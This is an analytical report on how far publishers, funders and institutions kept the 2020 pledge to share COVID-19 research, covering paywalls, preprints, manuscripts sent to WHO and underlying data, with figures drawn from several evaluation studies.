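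Hindawi lost the fees for good, because it could not later put those papers behind a paywall. Springer Nature temporarily stopped selling access to some articles but kept the right to charge again. It probably lost few subscriptions, since libraries still needed its journals for research on other subjects. COVID-19 accounted for only about 4% of the world's research output in 2020, according to a *Nature* analysis that Chiarelli and colleagues cite.

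### How many papers were free

Publishers largely kept the promise. Waltman and colleagues found that about 90% of roughly 150,000 peer-reviewed COVID-19 papers and other outputs from January 2020 to April 2021 were open access or free to read. San Torcuato and colleagues put the figure at 94% for 95,605 publications in PubMed up to 1 March 2021. Chiarelli and colleagues put it at 86% for the journal papers they collected up to October 2021 (46% open access and 40% free to read). Much of the difference probably comes from the databases used. PubMed, for example, covers mainly biomedicine and includes little of the social science written about the pandemic.

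Where the evaluators could tell whether a paper was linked to a signatory, 92% of signatory papers were free in some form, compared with 82% of the others. About 8% of the papers in signatory journals, or roughly 4,000, were still listed as closed. Some of these may be editorials or letters, which the promise did not cover, and others may be listed wrongly in Unpaywall, the database of free copies that all these studies used. But publishers probably also missed some papers they had promised to open.

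Signatories' papers on respiratory viruses were already more accessible before the pandemic, so the 10-point lead does not show that signing made the difference. Comparing the change in each group should correct for this, but the signatories had too little room to improve. In one version of the calculation, which used only authors who had published in all the groups compared, the free share of signatory papers rose from 94% for the earlier research to 99% for COVID-19, while the free share of other papers rose from 84% to 100%. Signing therefore appears to have had an effect of 5 − 16 = −11 points.

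The negative result does not show that the statement made papers less accessible, because the signatories started at 94% and could have gained at most 6 points. Even if they had made every paper free, the calculation would have given 6 − 16 = −10.

The result also depends heavily on which papers are compared. Vignola-Gagné and colleagues ran six versions of the comparison, with estimates from −11.8 to +9.5 points. Only those two extremes have ranges that exclude zero, and they have opposite signs. The team concluded that it could not attribute the high level of access to the statement. That seems right, because most non-signatories' papers were free too, and the science advisers had addressed their request to publishers generally, whether or not they had signed.

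### More free reading, but not more open access

The evaluators did find a difference in the kind of access. The table shows their figures, rounded to whole numbers, for COVID-19 papers published in 2020 and 2021.

| How the paper was available | In signatory journals | In signatory journals outside the five largest publishers | Non-signatory papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access journal | 38% | 66% | 58% |
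| Open access in a subscription journal | 12% | 7% | 6% |
| Free to read on the publisher's site, no licence | 35% | 7% | 14% |
| Free only as a copy in a repository | 7% | 16% | 5% |
| Any of these | 92% | 95% | 82% |

The five largest publishers published nearly all of the free-to-read papers in signatory journals. Nearly half of the papers in their signatory journals were free to read without a licence. Smaller signatories published a larger share of their papers in open access journals, so they had fewer paywalls to remove.

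Before the pandemic, only 17% of signatory papers on respiratory viruses were free to read in this way. The rise to 35% was 7 to 18 points larger than the rise among other papers across six versions of the comparison, although three of the uncertainty ranges include zero. This is the best evidence in the access figures that signing was associated with a change in behaviour. Publishers had promised to lift paywalls for the outbreak, and the large ones did so.

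Over the same period, the share of papers in open access journals stayed level for signatories but rose for non-signatories. Vignola-Gagné and colleagues suggest that the statement may have encouraged free reading in place of open access, though they stress that the statistical support is weak. This could happen because an author whose paper will be free to read anyway has less reason to pay for open access or choose an open access journal.

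A doctor can read a free paper that has no licence, but anyone who wants to translate it, reprint it or include it in a text-mining dataset may need the publisher's permission. San Torcuato and colleagues found no licence on 42% of the papers they counted as open, which included free-to-read papers. Across all the papers in their sample, 43% of Springer's, 47% of Elsevier's and 53% of Wiley's had no licence. Almost 30% of the free-to-read papers also had no copy in a repository, so if the publisher ended free access to one, readers might have nowhere else to find it.

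San Torcuato and colleagues also suggest that a missing licence can reduce a paper's influence. An Elsevier paper needed 51 citations to be in the most cited tenth of papers with a licence, but only 7 to be in the most cited tenth of those without one. That gap is too large for licences alone to explain. The comparison mixes research articles with letters and commentaries, which researchers cite less and whose authors have less reason to pay for open access.

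Vincent Larivière, who studies scholarly publishing, complained in The BMJ that most journals had only taken down a paywall and kept their commercial rights. The article also gives 46% as the share of signatories' COVID-19 papers that were genuinely open access, but in the evaluation that figure covers all COVID-19 journal papers. About half of the COVID-19 papers in signatories' journals were open access, compared with more than 60% of those in non-signatory journals.

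### After the emergency

The 2020 statement gave publishers the option of making papers free to read "at least for the duration of the outbreak", so they could restore their paywalls afterwards without breaking its terms. Robert Terry, a research programme manager at WHO, warned during the pandemic that much of the material would disappear again, as reported in Research Professional News' *Removal of paywalls on scientific research*. Chiarelli and colleagues wrote that some of it had already disappeared by June 2022. They did not say which publishers were responsible or how many papers were affected.

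Those publishers broke their promise if they closed their papers before the outbreak ended, but the statement did not define when that would be. WHO ended the international emergency on 5 May 2023. If that date counts as the end of the outbreak, any publisher that had put its papers back behind a paywall by June 2022 did so at least ten months too soon.

The best record of what happened next concerns the copies in PubMed Central. About a third of the collection had a Creative Commons licence, the standard kind for open access. Publishers had deposited all the rest, perhaps 230,000 articles, on special terms that lasted only as long as the emergency. When it ended, NLM asked them what they wanted to do. Their answers, as PubMed Central listed them in November 2024, were as follows:

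- Of the 57 publishers and journals on the list, 42 let their articles stay on the same footing as before. They include Elsevier, Springer Nature, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Science* journals.
- Another 13 still let people read the articles in PubMed Central but ended the right to reuse them. Among these are Wiley, Taylor & Francis, Sage, Oxford University Press and Wolters Kluwer.
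- The American Chemical Society and *The BMJ* withdrew the articles they had deposited on special terms.

So most publishers did not use their right to withdraw, and Terry's fear was largely unfounded for this archive. The loss of reuse rights was more serious, because three of the five largest academic publishers ended them. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *Update on Access to Coronavirus-Related Articles in PubMed Central (PMC) COVID-19 Collection* (2023) told people who had downloaded the articles in bulk to update their datasets, since the terms that allowed reuse had expired. A research group that had built a text-mining tool on those articles might have had to remove them from it, although anyone could still read the articles one by one.

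NLM has published the identifiers of all the articles involved, in files it last updated in August and September 2023, but not their total number. The sample that San Torcuato and colleagues drew gives a rough idea of the scale. It included 13,461 Wiley papers, of which 53%, about 7,100, had no licence. If Wiley had deposited most of these in PubMed Central, its decision ended reuse of several thousand papers from the first fourteen months of the pandemic alone. *The BMJ*'s publisher had 3,701 papers in the sample, so it could have withdrawn at most that many from the same period, and some of those surely had permanent licences.

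A paper removed from PubMed Central may still be free on its publisher's site. *The BMJ* reported in 2023 that Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley were still offering such papers free. Springer Nature has also kept its portal, *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Research Highlights*, online as a reference page. There seems to be no published count of the papers that publishers have put back behind a paywall. In June 2026, PubMed Central's description of the collection still referred readers to the list of publishers for the status of each publisher's articles.

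Publishers defended the time limit on financial grounds. One told Chiarelli and colleagues that opening the coronavirus papers did not mean opening everything else, and that it would move towards open publishing at a pace it could manage responsibly. A publisher that depends on subscriptions can make a small part of its output free in an emergency, but it would need another source of income to do so for every subject.

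Critics think that making an exception for coronavirus papers undermines the case for paywalls. An article in Rationale Magazine argued that the publishing system has already failed if governments have to ask for access to research during a global emergency. *The BMJ* pointed out that only about half of the papers on climate change were available in the same way, even though Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley had signed a United Nations compact on sustainable development. The publishers' argument explains why they did not open all their journals, but it is a weaker reason for closing coronavirus papers again, because by 2023 most of these were two or three years old and publishers could hardly expect to earn much from selling them.

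The Royal Society, by contrast, published all its COVID-19 articles under a permanent open licence and promised to continue at least until the pandemic was over. Once this policy ends, new papers may again cost money to publish or read, but those published during the emergency will stay open.

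## Results shared before publication

Free access to a journal article helps only after it is published, which can take months. Drzymalla, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19-Related manuscripts*, examined 39,243 COVID-19 preprints from 2020 and 2021. For those that later appeared in a journal, they estimated a median of 178 days between preprint and publication. For preprints on bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main servers for biology and medicine, they could count from the first version, and the median was 205 days.

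The 2020 statement promised that, before publication, findings would go onto preprint servers, where anyone could read them, and journals would send manuscripts to WHO as soon as authors submitted them. The first promise mostly failed. Several publishers kept the second for a time, until WHO had more manuscripts than it wanted.

### How many papers had a preprint

Preprints were most prominent at the start of the pandemic. Europe PMC is an open database of life science preprints and journal articles. Levchenko, Parkin and colleagues (2024) report in *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC* that preprints made up more than 30% of the COVID-19 research published in the first two months. Drzymalla and colleagues found more journal articles than preprints in every month, but many of the articles were commentaries or other pieces without data. Preprints outnumbered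 the articles that reported study results only in January and February 2020. The number of new preprints peaked at 3,453 in May 2020 and settled at between 1,000 and 2,000 a month from August onwards.

But the pledge was about preprints posted before journal publication, so the relevant figure is the share of journal papers with an earlier preprint.

| Source | Papers counted | Share with a preprint |
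|---|---|---|
| Waltman and colleagues | All peer-reviewed COVID-19 work, January 2020 to April 2021 | 5% |
| Chiarelli and colleagues | Papers in signatory journals | 12% |
| Chiarelli and colleagues | Papers with a signatory funder or institution | almost 20% |
| Chiarelli and colleagues | Papers with no link to a signatory | 5% |
| Levchenko and colleagues | COVID-19 journal articles in Europe PMC, 2020 to 2023 | roughly 2–7% |

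The figures differ partly because the studies counted different papers. Waltman and colleagues included all fields and counted book chapters and conference papers as well as journal articles. Preprints are less common in some of those fields than in biology. Most of the papers that Chiarelli and colleagues had to leave out lacked funding information. Excluding them raises the study's percentages if researchers with grants post preprints more often than others.

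Matching a preprint to the paper it became is also hard. Europe PMC uses the preprint server's link if there is one. Otherwise a program compares titles and first authors' surnames, so it can miss a pair if the title changed during peer review. In the data of Drzymalla and colleagues, Research Square held 21% of the preprints, about 8,200, but only 0.7% of the preprints they could match to a paper, about 54. Since Springer Nature's authors posted there during peer review, it is hard to believe that fewer than one in a hundred reached a journal. Most of the links were probably missing.

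But even better matching would have found no preprint for most papers. Waltman and colleagues thought the true share with a preprint was probably a little above their 5%. They counted about 40,000 preprints and 150,000 peer-reviewed papers over the same period, so even if every preprint had become one of those papers, only 27% of the papers would have had one. And many preprints don't become papers. Chiarelli and colleagues traced 47% of the COVID-19 preprints on bioRxiv to a journal, 39% on medRxiv, 32% on arXiv and 18% on SSRN. If the overall rate was 40%, about 16,000 papers, or 11%, had a preprint.

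The higher share for signatory funders and institutions fits the idea that they influence researchers more than journals do, since they deal with them long before anyone submits a paper. But it may also reflect the kind of research they support. The estimated effect of signing, between 5 and 29 percentage points depending on the model, may also include what signatories did about the pandemic on their own initiative. Chiarelli and colleagues add that the Zika and Ebola statements may already have influenced how organisations responded in January 2020, and that they could not control for other appeals for openness, such as UNESCO's in October 2020.

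Preprints had also been more common among signatories of the 2016 statement, though still rare. Between 2016 and 2020, 7% of their Zika papers had an earlier preprint, compared with 2% of other Zika papers.

### Encouragement without a requirement

Chiarelli and colleagues found no signatory that required preprints. They report that most funders and publishers pointed to policies they already had, such as telling authors that preprints were allowed. Levchenko and colleagues report that several funding agencies encouraged or required preprints during the pandemic, but do not name those that required them. Chiarelli and colleagues may therefore have missed a few such rules, though these cannot have covered much of the research.

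The publishers Hindawi and the Royal Society strongly encouraged authors to post preprints. PLOS offered to pass manuscripts on to bioRxiv if the author agreed, and Springer Nature did the same with Research Square. eLife went further and made preprints the default for all research submissions in March 2020. In July 2021 it began reviewing only preprinted papers, but it offered to deposit the manuscript for any author who had not yet done so, which meant the rule required little more than the author's permission.

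F1000, another signatory, did not need a rule because its platforms publish articles after basic checks and organise peer review afterwards. Every article therefore starts out as something like a preprint. By April 2021 the platforms had published 364 COVID-19 articles, a tiny part of the literature.

Few others did what eLife did. RoRI's *Commitments to early sharing of research and data during the pandemic fall short* reports that no group felt it could take full responsibility for the promise, for instance by making preprints compulsory. A journal that acts alone risks losing authors who dislike the rule to competitors. If all the large publishers adopted the rule at the same time, those authors would have far fewer places to go. A joint statement is a good opportunity to arrange this, and the five largest publishers all signed the 2020 one. But it committed them only to "help ensure"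 that preprints appeared, so none of them could count on the others to impose a requirement. Waltman and colleagues recommend that funders, publishers and institutions consider making preprints compulsory, at least in emergencies.

The low numbers also suggest that fear of rejection was not the main reason authors held back, since most could have posted preprints at little risk but did not. The journals had promised not to penalise early sharing, and Levchenko and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which 91% of the life and earth science journals surveyed accepted papers that were already preprints. Drzymalla and colleagues point out that some journals still refused them, and an author might not know which.

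The best evidence on authors' motives comes from people who posted preprints. Rzayeva, Oliveira Henriques and colleagues (2023), in *The experiences of COVID-19 preprint authors*, surveyed 673 of them, about 6% of those invited. Of these, 86% wanted to share their work early and quickly, and 31% wanted more feedback. Two thirds had never posted a preprint before 2020, and 78% of these newcomers intended to post at least some of their future work. People who liked the experience were probably more willing to answer, so that figure may be too high. Nobody surveyed the authors who decided against a preprint, so their reasons are largely guesswork. Many doctors may not have been used to preprints, as medRxiv had opened only in 2019. Others may have expected a journal to publish quickly enough.

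### The COVID-19 Rapid Review Initiative

Journals were in fact trying to publish faster. The COVID-19 Rapid Review Initiative, which began in April 2020, grew to 22 members. They included large commercial publishers, small non-profit ones, preprint servers and platforms for reviewing preprints. Waltman and colleagues describe what it set up:

- More than 2,000 researchers from 110 countries agreed to review papers at short notice for any member journal.
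- A journal that rejected a paper could pass it to another publisher together with the reviews, so that the next editor did not have to start again.
- The members promoted preprints and supported two services for reviewing them. One was Outbreak Science PREreview, where readers could review preprints about the outbreak, and the other was *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19*, an MIT Press journal that commissioned reviews of selected preprints.

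Waltman and colleagues found that COVID-19 papers went from submission to publication substantially faster, on average, than similar papers on other subjects. It is unclear how much of this was due to the initiative, because journals everywhere were giving the coronavirus priority. In The Scientist's *Journals, Peer Reviewers Cope with Surge in COVID-19 Publications*, Edward Campion, executive editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, said that the journal was receiving up to 40 coronavirus submissions a day and that its virologists sometimes reviewed a paper in less than 24 hours.

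The other results were weaker. The review of preprints remained small and experimental. According to a notice that ALPSP (2021), an association of scholarly publishers, circulated for the initiative, preprints had been less common than the initiative's members had wanted. The members had no more power over authors than the signatories of the Wellcome statement did.

The speed may not have lasted either. An early analysis of medRxiv, which Drzymalla and colleagues cite, put the median time from preprint to journal at 46 days for COVID-19 work and 141 days for everything else. It covered preprints from the first half of 2020, and slower papers had not yet come out, so it made journals look faster than they were. The later estimate of 178 days accounts for this and is close to the 166 days another study found for bioRxiv before the pandemic. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but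 it shows no sign of a lasting increase in speed. Chiarelli and colleagues also expected review to return to its old pace because reviewers could not keep up the effort.

### Did unreviewed work mislead people?

Some people thought results were already coming out too fast. An opinion article published by BMJ objected that speed was taking priority over quality, and that public debate about unchecked findings led to confusion and false confidence. There is evidence for part of this. Drzymalla and colleagues cite an analysis of news stories based on preprints, which found that only about half mentioned that the findings were uncertain. They also note that preprints usually stay online indefinitely, so people can keep citing a claim after other scientists have refuted it.

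The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv had always checked for incomplete manuscripts, plagiarism, unscientific claims and biosecurity threats. For the coronavirus, according to Chiarelli and colleagues, they added a stricter screen for work that could do harm, and turned away papers that predicted COVID-19 treatments from computation alone. But screeners do not check whether a clinical study was well designed or its statistics are right.

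Comparisons of preprints with their published versions are fairly reassuring. Rzayeva and colleagues summarise three. The first found that many abstracts had barely changed. The second compared methods and key results and found no compelling evidence that preprints were less trustworthy. The third found that most clinical studies on medRxiv kept the same overall conclusions after peer review.

These comparisons include only preprints that a journal eventually accepted, which is a serious limitation. By January 2022 Drzymalla and colleagues could find a published version for 36% of the COVID-19 preprints on bioRxiv and medRxiv, and they estimated that more than half would never have one. Some researchers will have moved on, or found that newer data had made their paper pointless. But if journals reject bad studies more often than good ones, the preprints left out of the comparisons contain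 a larger share of bad studies.

Readers' comments only partly made up for the missing review. In the survey by Rzayeva and colleagues, 53% of authors had received some feedback on their preprint, and about a quarter of them described it as detailed. Most of the feedback was sent privately, such as by email, so other readers could not see what problems it raised. Authors also said journal review was more likely than feedback on the preprint to lead to major changes in their work.

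Peer-reviewed journals also published false results. *The Lancet* retracted a large, peer-reviewed study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were trying against COVID-19. Chiarelli and colleagues list such retractions among the drawbacks of faster review.

They also found that preprints were useful to people who could judge them. One person they interviewed said that government advisers regularly reviewed preprints, and official bodies including the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control cited them. Policy documents cited 12% of signatories' COVID-19 preprints, compared with 3% of their earlier preprints on respiratory viruses. A citation does not show that the preprint was right or that the document relied on it.

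No one seems to have counted how many decisions were made worse by false preprints, or better by true ones that came out six months early. The objection that preprints can be false applies more to newspapers than to epidemiologists, who know that a preprint is provisional. It is a reason for stricter screening and clearer labels, but not for making health agencies wait for the journal version, because agencies have the staff to assess a preprint and may have to decide within days.

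### Manuscripts sent to the WHO

Sending a manuscript to WHO in confidence avoids misleading the public. It also lets WHO see results whose authors do not want to post a preprint. In principle, the promise gave WHO every paper months before it appeared in a journal.

Five publishers described to Waltman and colleagues how they had carried out the statement, and four of them mentioned sending papers to WHO:

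- eLife told authors about the arrangement in the email they received after submitting, and for an initial period its staff sent the manuscripts by hand.
- PLOS sent all its COVID-19 articles. It used the email that notified authors to suggest a preprint to anyone who had not yet posted one.
- Hindawi also informed its authors and sent their articles until WHO asked it to stop, because WHO was "inundated".
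- Springer Nature gave authors 24 hours to raise concerns, then sent a copy of every COVID-19 research article that its journals had received and put through peer review. It stopped on 26 November 2020 by agreement with WHO.

The promise applied to papers on submission, but Springer Nature did not send WHO those that an editor rejected without review. Some of these may have been sound, since editors sometimes reject good work because it is too specialised for the journal. WHO later asked one publisher to stop sharing papers and agreed with another to do so, so the promise did not end because publishers lost interest. Yet by the end of November 2020, the worst winter of the pandemic had barely begun in Europe and North America.

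Chiarelli and colleagues conclude that the statement was effective in getting papers to WHO, but they give no figures. There seems to be no public account of how many manuscripts WHO received, who read them or whether any changed its advice. The evaluators were well placed to ask, since their advisory group included Robert Terry, the WHO research manager who had warned about paywalls returning. WHO did build a public database of COVID-19 research, but it compiled this from daily searches of bibliographic databases and other sources, which would mostly find work that was already public. Its scientific briefs also cited preprints. Confidential use of a manuscript would leave few traces, so the lack of a public account doesn't show that nobody at WHO read them. But there is no evidence that the arrangement achieved anything that preprints would not have.

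By a rough estimate, WHO would have needed about ten people working eight hours every day of the week to decide which manuscripts were important. Authors published about 150,000 peer-reviewed COVID-19 papers in the sixteen months to April 2021, or some 310 a day. Suppose that half of these came from journals that sent their manuscripts to WHO, and that these journals rejected one manuscript for each one they accepted. WHO would then have received about 310 manuscripts a day, some of them more than once as authors tried one journal after another. At 15 minutes each, that is 78 hours of reading a day. Ten readers is a feasible number for an organisation like WHO, but they would have had to understand virology, epidemiology and clinical medicine, and someone would have had to hire them in the first weeks of a pandemic. The statement's five commitments did not provide for this.

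The signatories promised to deliver information without establishing what WHO could do with it, so a publisher could keep the promise without helping anyone. Limiting what to send might have made the promise more useful. Editors already read every submission, so they could have forwarded only those with immediate implications for public health, with a sentence on why. If one in a hundred submissions qualified, WHO would have received three a day. Editors would have missed some important papers, but an official with three hundred manuscripts waiting would also miss some.

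Other agencies handled the volume of research by selecting from it. From April 2020 to December 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a weekly digest that typically summarised between 11 and 19 papers and preprints. The people Chiarelli et al. interviewed did not consider information overload a major problem, because they relied on colleagues and digests like this one to decide what to read. Anyone can find a preprint, so the work of sorting does not fall on one organisation, as it does when manuscripts are sent to a single office.

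Direct contact sometimes worked better than either. A member of a public health agency told the evaluators that when the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, WHO spoke in detail with South Africa, whose scientists shared all their findings well before publishing any of them.

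## Sharing of the underlying data

A preprint or journal article contains conclusions and usually some summary tables. To check the work or use it for another purpose, other researchers often need the data behind it. The signatories of the 2020 statement had promised to help get this data shared quickly. People usually cite the virus's genome as an example of successful data sharing.

### The virus genome

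Edward Holmes, a virologist at the University of Sydney, released the first genome on virological.org, a discussion site for virus researchers. He posted it for a consortium led by Yong-Zhen Zhang of Fudan University in Shanghai. The post, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome*, is dated 10 January 2020, though some accounts put it a day later. Four more genomes appeared on 12 January in the database of GISAID, a platform launched in 2008 for sharing bird flu data.

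Wellcome published the 2020 statement three weeks after Holmes's post, so the statement cannot have caused the release. The team's preprint describing its work, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), *Complete genome characterisation of a novel coronavirus*, also has an identifier dated 24 January, a week before the statement. Still, an academic interviewed by Chiarelli and colleagues described the statement as a reminder to share and gave the original sequence as an example.

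Laboratories used the released sequence to design diagnostic tests, and vaccine developers could start work without a sample of the virus. In the SARS outbreak of 2003, identifying and sequencing the virus took almost three months, although the technology was also slower then.

The journals' assurance of 2016 may have helped a little, since it meant that posting the sequence should not stop the team from publishing a paper. But geneticists had shared sequences for decades, and most research funders already required grantees to share them. A coronavirus genome is also unusually easy to share. It is a string of about 30,000 letters in a standard format, it does not identify the patient, and public databases for it already existed. Little of the other data researchers collected in the pandemic had all these advantages.

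### Papers, preprints and trials

Waltman and colleagues concluded that the promise to share data "has not been fulfilled", with genomes as the notable exception. But researchers have to combine genomes with clinical records to learn which patients will become severely ill or whether a mutation weakens a vaccine.

The earliest evidence comes from *Global academic response to COVID-19* (Helliwell, Bolton and colleagues, 2020), which covers 398 COVID-19 studies published by 24 March 2020 and 55 studies of MERS, a related disease, from the same months a year earlier. The researchers counted data as available if a study's authors supplied it with the paper, put it in a repository or offered it on request, and wrote to them if the paper was unclear. By this generous standard, 26.1% of the COVID-19 studies and 18.2% of the MERS studies had available data. With so few MERS studies, the 8-point gap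 could easily be due to chance.

*COVID-19: Where is the data?* (Larrègue, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) made a larger comparison, of 7,394 COVID-19 preprints and 5,350 on other subjects, posted on medRxiv between January and early November 2020. medRxiv requires every author to provide a data availability statement, and an automated search for key phrases classified about four fifths of these statements. Authors declared their data available in only 11.2% of the COVID-19 preprints, slightly more than in the other group. They offered data on request far more often, in 42.8% of the COVID-19 preprints and 52% of the others.

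Larrègue and colleagues concluded that a pandemic was not enough to change scientific practice radically and that the Wellcome statement had little effect. The comparison supports the first conclusion better than the second. Many authors in both groups worked under the same funders and published in the same journals, so the comparison could miss a general increase in openness caused by the statement. But the statement covered only coronavirus research, so if it had strongly influenced the people who wrote these preprints, the COVID-19 group should have been well ahead.

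In earlier studies cited by McGuinness and Sheppard (2021) in *A descriptive analysis of the data availability statements accompanying medRxiv preprints*, most offers to share data on request proved false when someone asked. The chance of getting the data also falls as a paper ages. About 8% of the COVID-19 preprints that Larrègue and colleagues collected offered the data only on "reasonable" request, which leaves the author to decide what is reasonable.

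McGuinness and Sheppard themselves classified 3,938 medRxiv preprints on all subjects, posted up to 1 May 2020, and found open data for 23.1%. This is about twice the figure from Larrègue and colleagues, probably because the definitions differed. McGuinness and Sheppard counted data printed in the paper or its supplement as open, and accepted authors' statements that all the data were there.

Data from individual patients is especially useful in clinical trials. Researchers usually need it to find out, for example, whether a drug helps only patients who already need oxygen, though published averages are enough to combine the overall results of several small trials. *Promotion of data sharing needs more than an emergency*, by Merson and colleagues, covers 132,545 studies registered in 2019 and 2020. Researchers planned to share individual patients' data from only 11.2% of them. Among studies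 registered in 2020, the figure was 13.7% for COVID-19 and 11.7% for other diseases outside the WHO's list of epidemic threats.

In these percentages, a missing answer counts as a no, and about half of the records had no answer. Several registries, including those of India and the European Union, had passed on no information. Among the studies with an answer, 22.8% planned to share and 59.7% did not. So the proportion willing to share was probably higher than 11.2%, but refusals still outnumbered offers by more than two to one. The figures also describe intentions at registration, normally before a trial has results to share.

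Borghi, Payne and colleagues (2022), in *Open Science and COVID-19 Randomized Controlled Trials*, looked at what happened once trials were published. They found 539 papers from before 2022 on randomised trials of drugs and other pharmaceutical treatments for COVID-19. Signatory publishers had published 83% of them. A data availability statement accompanied 331 papers:

- In 251 of these, readers had to ask the authors, the sponsor or someone else for the data.
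- Another 25 said that the data was in the paper or its supplement.
- Only 19 named a repository, and only 7 of those gave a link that led to a page with access to the data.

That is one working link for every 77 trial papers. Borghi and colleagues accept that a clear procedure for requesting data can count as openness, since trial records are sensitive. They did not test whether requests succeeded, so some of the 251 groups may well have shared their data with anyone who had a good reason to ask. But a researcher who wanted to pool the trials would have had to negotiate with most of the groups separately.

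### What happened when journals required open data

McGuinness and Sheppard also tested whether a journal's rules affect data availability statements, by comparing the statement in a preprint with the one in the published version of the same paper. Of the 151 papers they could compare, 57 were published in journals that required open data and 94 in journals that only encouraged it or had no rule.

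| Journal's policy | Papers | Open data in the preprint | Open data in the published paper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required open data | 57 | 33.3% | 61.4% | +28.1 points |
| Did not require it | 94 | 20.2% | 22.3% | +2.1 points |

The two changes differ by 26 points. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the estimate is imprecise but unlikely to be due to chance alone. No paper became less open at a journal with a requirement, while eight did at the other journals.

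This is better evidence than a comparison of published papers alone, because each paper has the same authors and data before and after. It doesn't remove every difference between the groups, because authors who already intended to release their data may have chosen journals that required it and waited for acceptance before depositing it. The higher starting figure, 33% against 20%, suggests that some authors did choose journals this way. The sample also includes only preprints that journals had published by late May 2020, less than a tenth of the total.

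Even so, the figures suggest that journals could have done much more about the data commitment. McGuinness and Sheppard cite a sample of 318 biomedical journals, of which only about a fifth required data sharing. The 2020 statement did not ask signatory journals to introduce such a rule.

### Papers linked to signatories

The comparison of signatories with everyone else seems more favourable to the statement. Chiarelli and colleagues found data availability statements in 42% to 45% of COVID-19 papers, with little difference between signatory papers and others. But among papers that had one, 22% to 24% of signatory papers named a repository from the evaluators' list, compared with just under 5% of the others.

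These are shares of the papers with a statement. To get the share of all papers, one has to multiply:

- Signatory papers: 0.44 × 0.23 ≈ 0.10, or about 10%.
- Other papers: 0.44 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02, or about 2%.

The 10% and 2% figures are more likely to be right, because the evaluation's text indicates that the 22% to 24% is not a share of all papers. The chart could be read as showing that it is, in which case no multiplication is needed.

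These figures may be too low for another reason. The evaluators' search found only 62% of the statements present, so the true share of papers with one may have been about 71% (0.44 ÷ 0.62). If the search missed the same proportion in both groups, and the missed statements named repositories as often as the rest, about 16% of signatory papers and 4% of the others named a repository. On any of these estimates, signatory papers named a repository four or five times as often as the others, but most signatory papers named none.

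As with preprints, this gap alone does not show that signing had an effect, because signatories may have been ahead before the pandemic. The evaluators tried to compare how the two groups changed but could not estimate an effect on data deposits. They found no extra increase in data availability statements among signatories and could not tell whether such statements had become more common during the pandemic.

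Papers linked to signatories quite likely led in data sharing before COVID-19. Between 2016 and 2020, 7% of Zika papers linked to signatories of the 2016 statement reported a data deposit, compared with 3% of other Zika papers. The subject of the research may also matter. If signatory funders supported more genetic research, their papers would name repositories more often simply because geneticists routinely deposit sequences.

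In 2020 and 2021, 59% of signatories' COVID-19 preprints had a data availability statement, compared with 38% of their preprints on other respiratory viruses. The Wellcome statement could explain this difference, since it covered only COVID-19, but so could the pandemic itself, which gave authors more reason to expect that others would want their data.

### The Surgisphere papers

In May 2020, two signatory journals each published a study based on data that hardly anyone had seen. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that claimed to have collected patient records from hundreds of hospitals. One study, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, examined heart disease and the use of blood pressure drugs in COVID-19 patients. The other, in *The Lancet*, reported that patients who took hydroxychloroquine were more likely to die. Within days, WHO paused the hydroxychloroquine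 part of its international trial.

Outside researchers noticed figures that seemed implausible and asked for the data. Surgisphere refused to give the full records to independent reviewers, citing confidentiality and its agreements with clients. WHO resumed its trial on 3 June. The next day, both journals retracted the papers because the company's co-authors could not verify the data either.

Larrègue and colleagues point out that the Surgisphere articles included detailed tables that might pass for compliance with the Wellcome statement. But tables can look consistent even if the patients don't exist. To check that the patients are real, someone has to see the original records or contact the hospitals that supposedly supplied them.

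A rule requiring authors to deposit their data might have stopped the papers, but only if the journals had applied it strictly. Most such rules exempt confidential patient data, and confidentiality was the reason Surgisphere gave for its refusal. The editors would also have needed an independent person to inspect the records in private before publication. Two papers are too few to show how common such cases were, but they do show that a serious failure could get past peer review at leading journals, and that the problem emerged within weeks once outsiders asked for the data.

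### Why researchers did not share

The reasons interviewees had given after the Ebola epidemic, such as patient confidentiality and fear of losing credit, still applied in 2020. Removing names from a dataset is often not enough to protect confidentiality. Suppose a hospital publishes the records of 200 COVID-19 patients with each person's age in years, sex and week of admission. With 80 possible ages, two sexes and ten weeks, there are 1,600 combinations. If the patients were spread evenly over them, about 88% would have a combination that no other patient shared. A neighbour who knew a patient's age and when she went into hospital could probably find her record and read the rest of it.

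The hospital can reduce this risk by giving ages in ten-year bands. That leaves 160 combinations, and about 29% of the patients would still be unique. Real patients are not spread evenly, so the true figures would be somewhat lower, but some risk would remain. Removing more detail would make the data less useful for studying how age affects the disease.

One solution is to let researchers analyse the records without releasing them. The International COVID-19 Data Alliance, which Health Data Research UK convened in 2020, built a secure online workbench for accredited researchers and tried to link nearly 100 collections of data. This protects patients better than an open file, but access is slower and an organisation has to run it. A well-run controlled archive would also not count as open in McGuinness and Sheppard's classification, so openness is a poor measure of good practice for patient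 records.

Preparing data for other people also takes work. Someone has to explain what each column means, convert the units and describe how the team handled missing values. In an epidemic, the people who could do this are often treating patients or running the trial. Without common standards, the user has to do much of the work instead. Johns Hopkins University's COVID-19 dashboard combined case counts from thousands of government and media sources, and Chiarelli and colleagues describe the effort as gargantuan. Some signatory universities employed data stewards to help their researchers. Ireland's Health Research Board required applicants for COVID-19 grants to submit a data management plan, so that they had to think about the work before the project began.

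The journals' assurance did not remove the risk that a rival would publish first. GISAID offers scientists who deposit virus sequences some protection. Users must identify themselves, agree not to republish the data without permission, and acknowledge the contributors in their papers. Many scientists welcomed these terms, and GISAID became the most popular primary source of coronavirus genomes. But researchers who combine GISAID sequences with other data may be unable to release the combined dataset, which prevents others from fully checking their work. Open databases such as GenBank do not restrict republication, but they give contributors less control.

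Waltman and colleagues recommend that journals require formal citations of datasets, as they do for papers. That could help researchers get credit for the data they share, if the people who award jobs and grants count such citations.

Scientists in poorer countries have another reason to hesitate before sharing their data. Better-funded groups abroad can often analyse it sooner, and richer countries may benefit first from any resulting vaccine or treatment. Chiarelli and colleagues report that high-income countries benefited more from open sharing in the pandemic because they had more money and equipment to use the information. Supporters of GISAID's terms see them partly as a way for countries to keep some control over the data they contribute.

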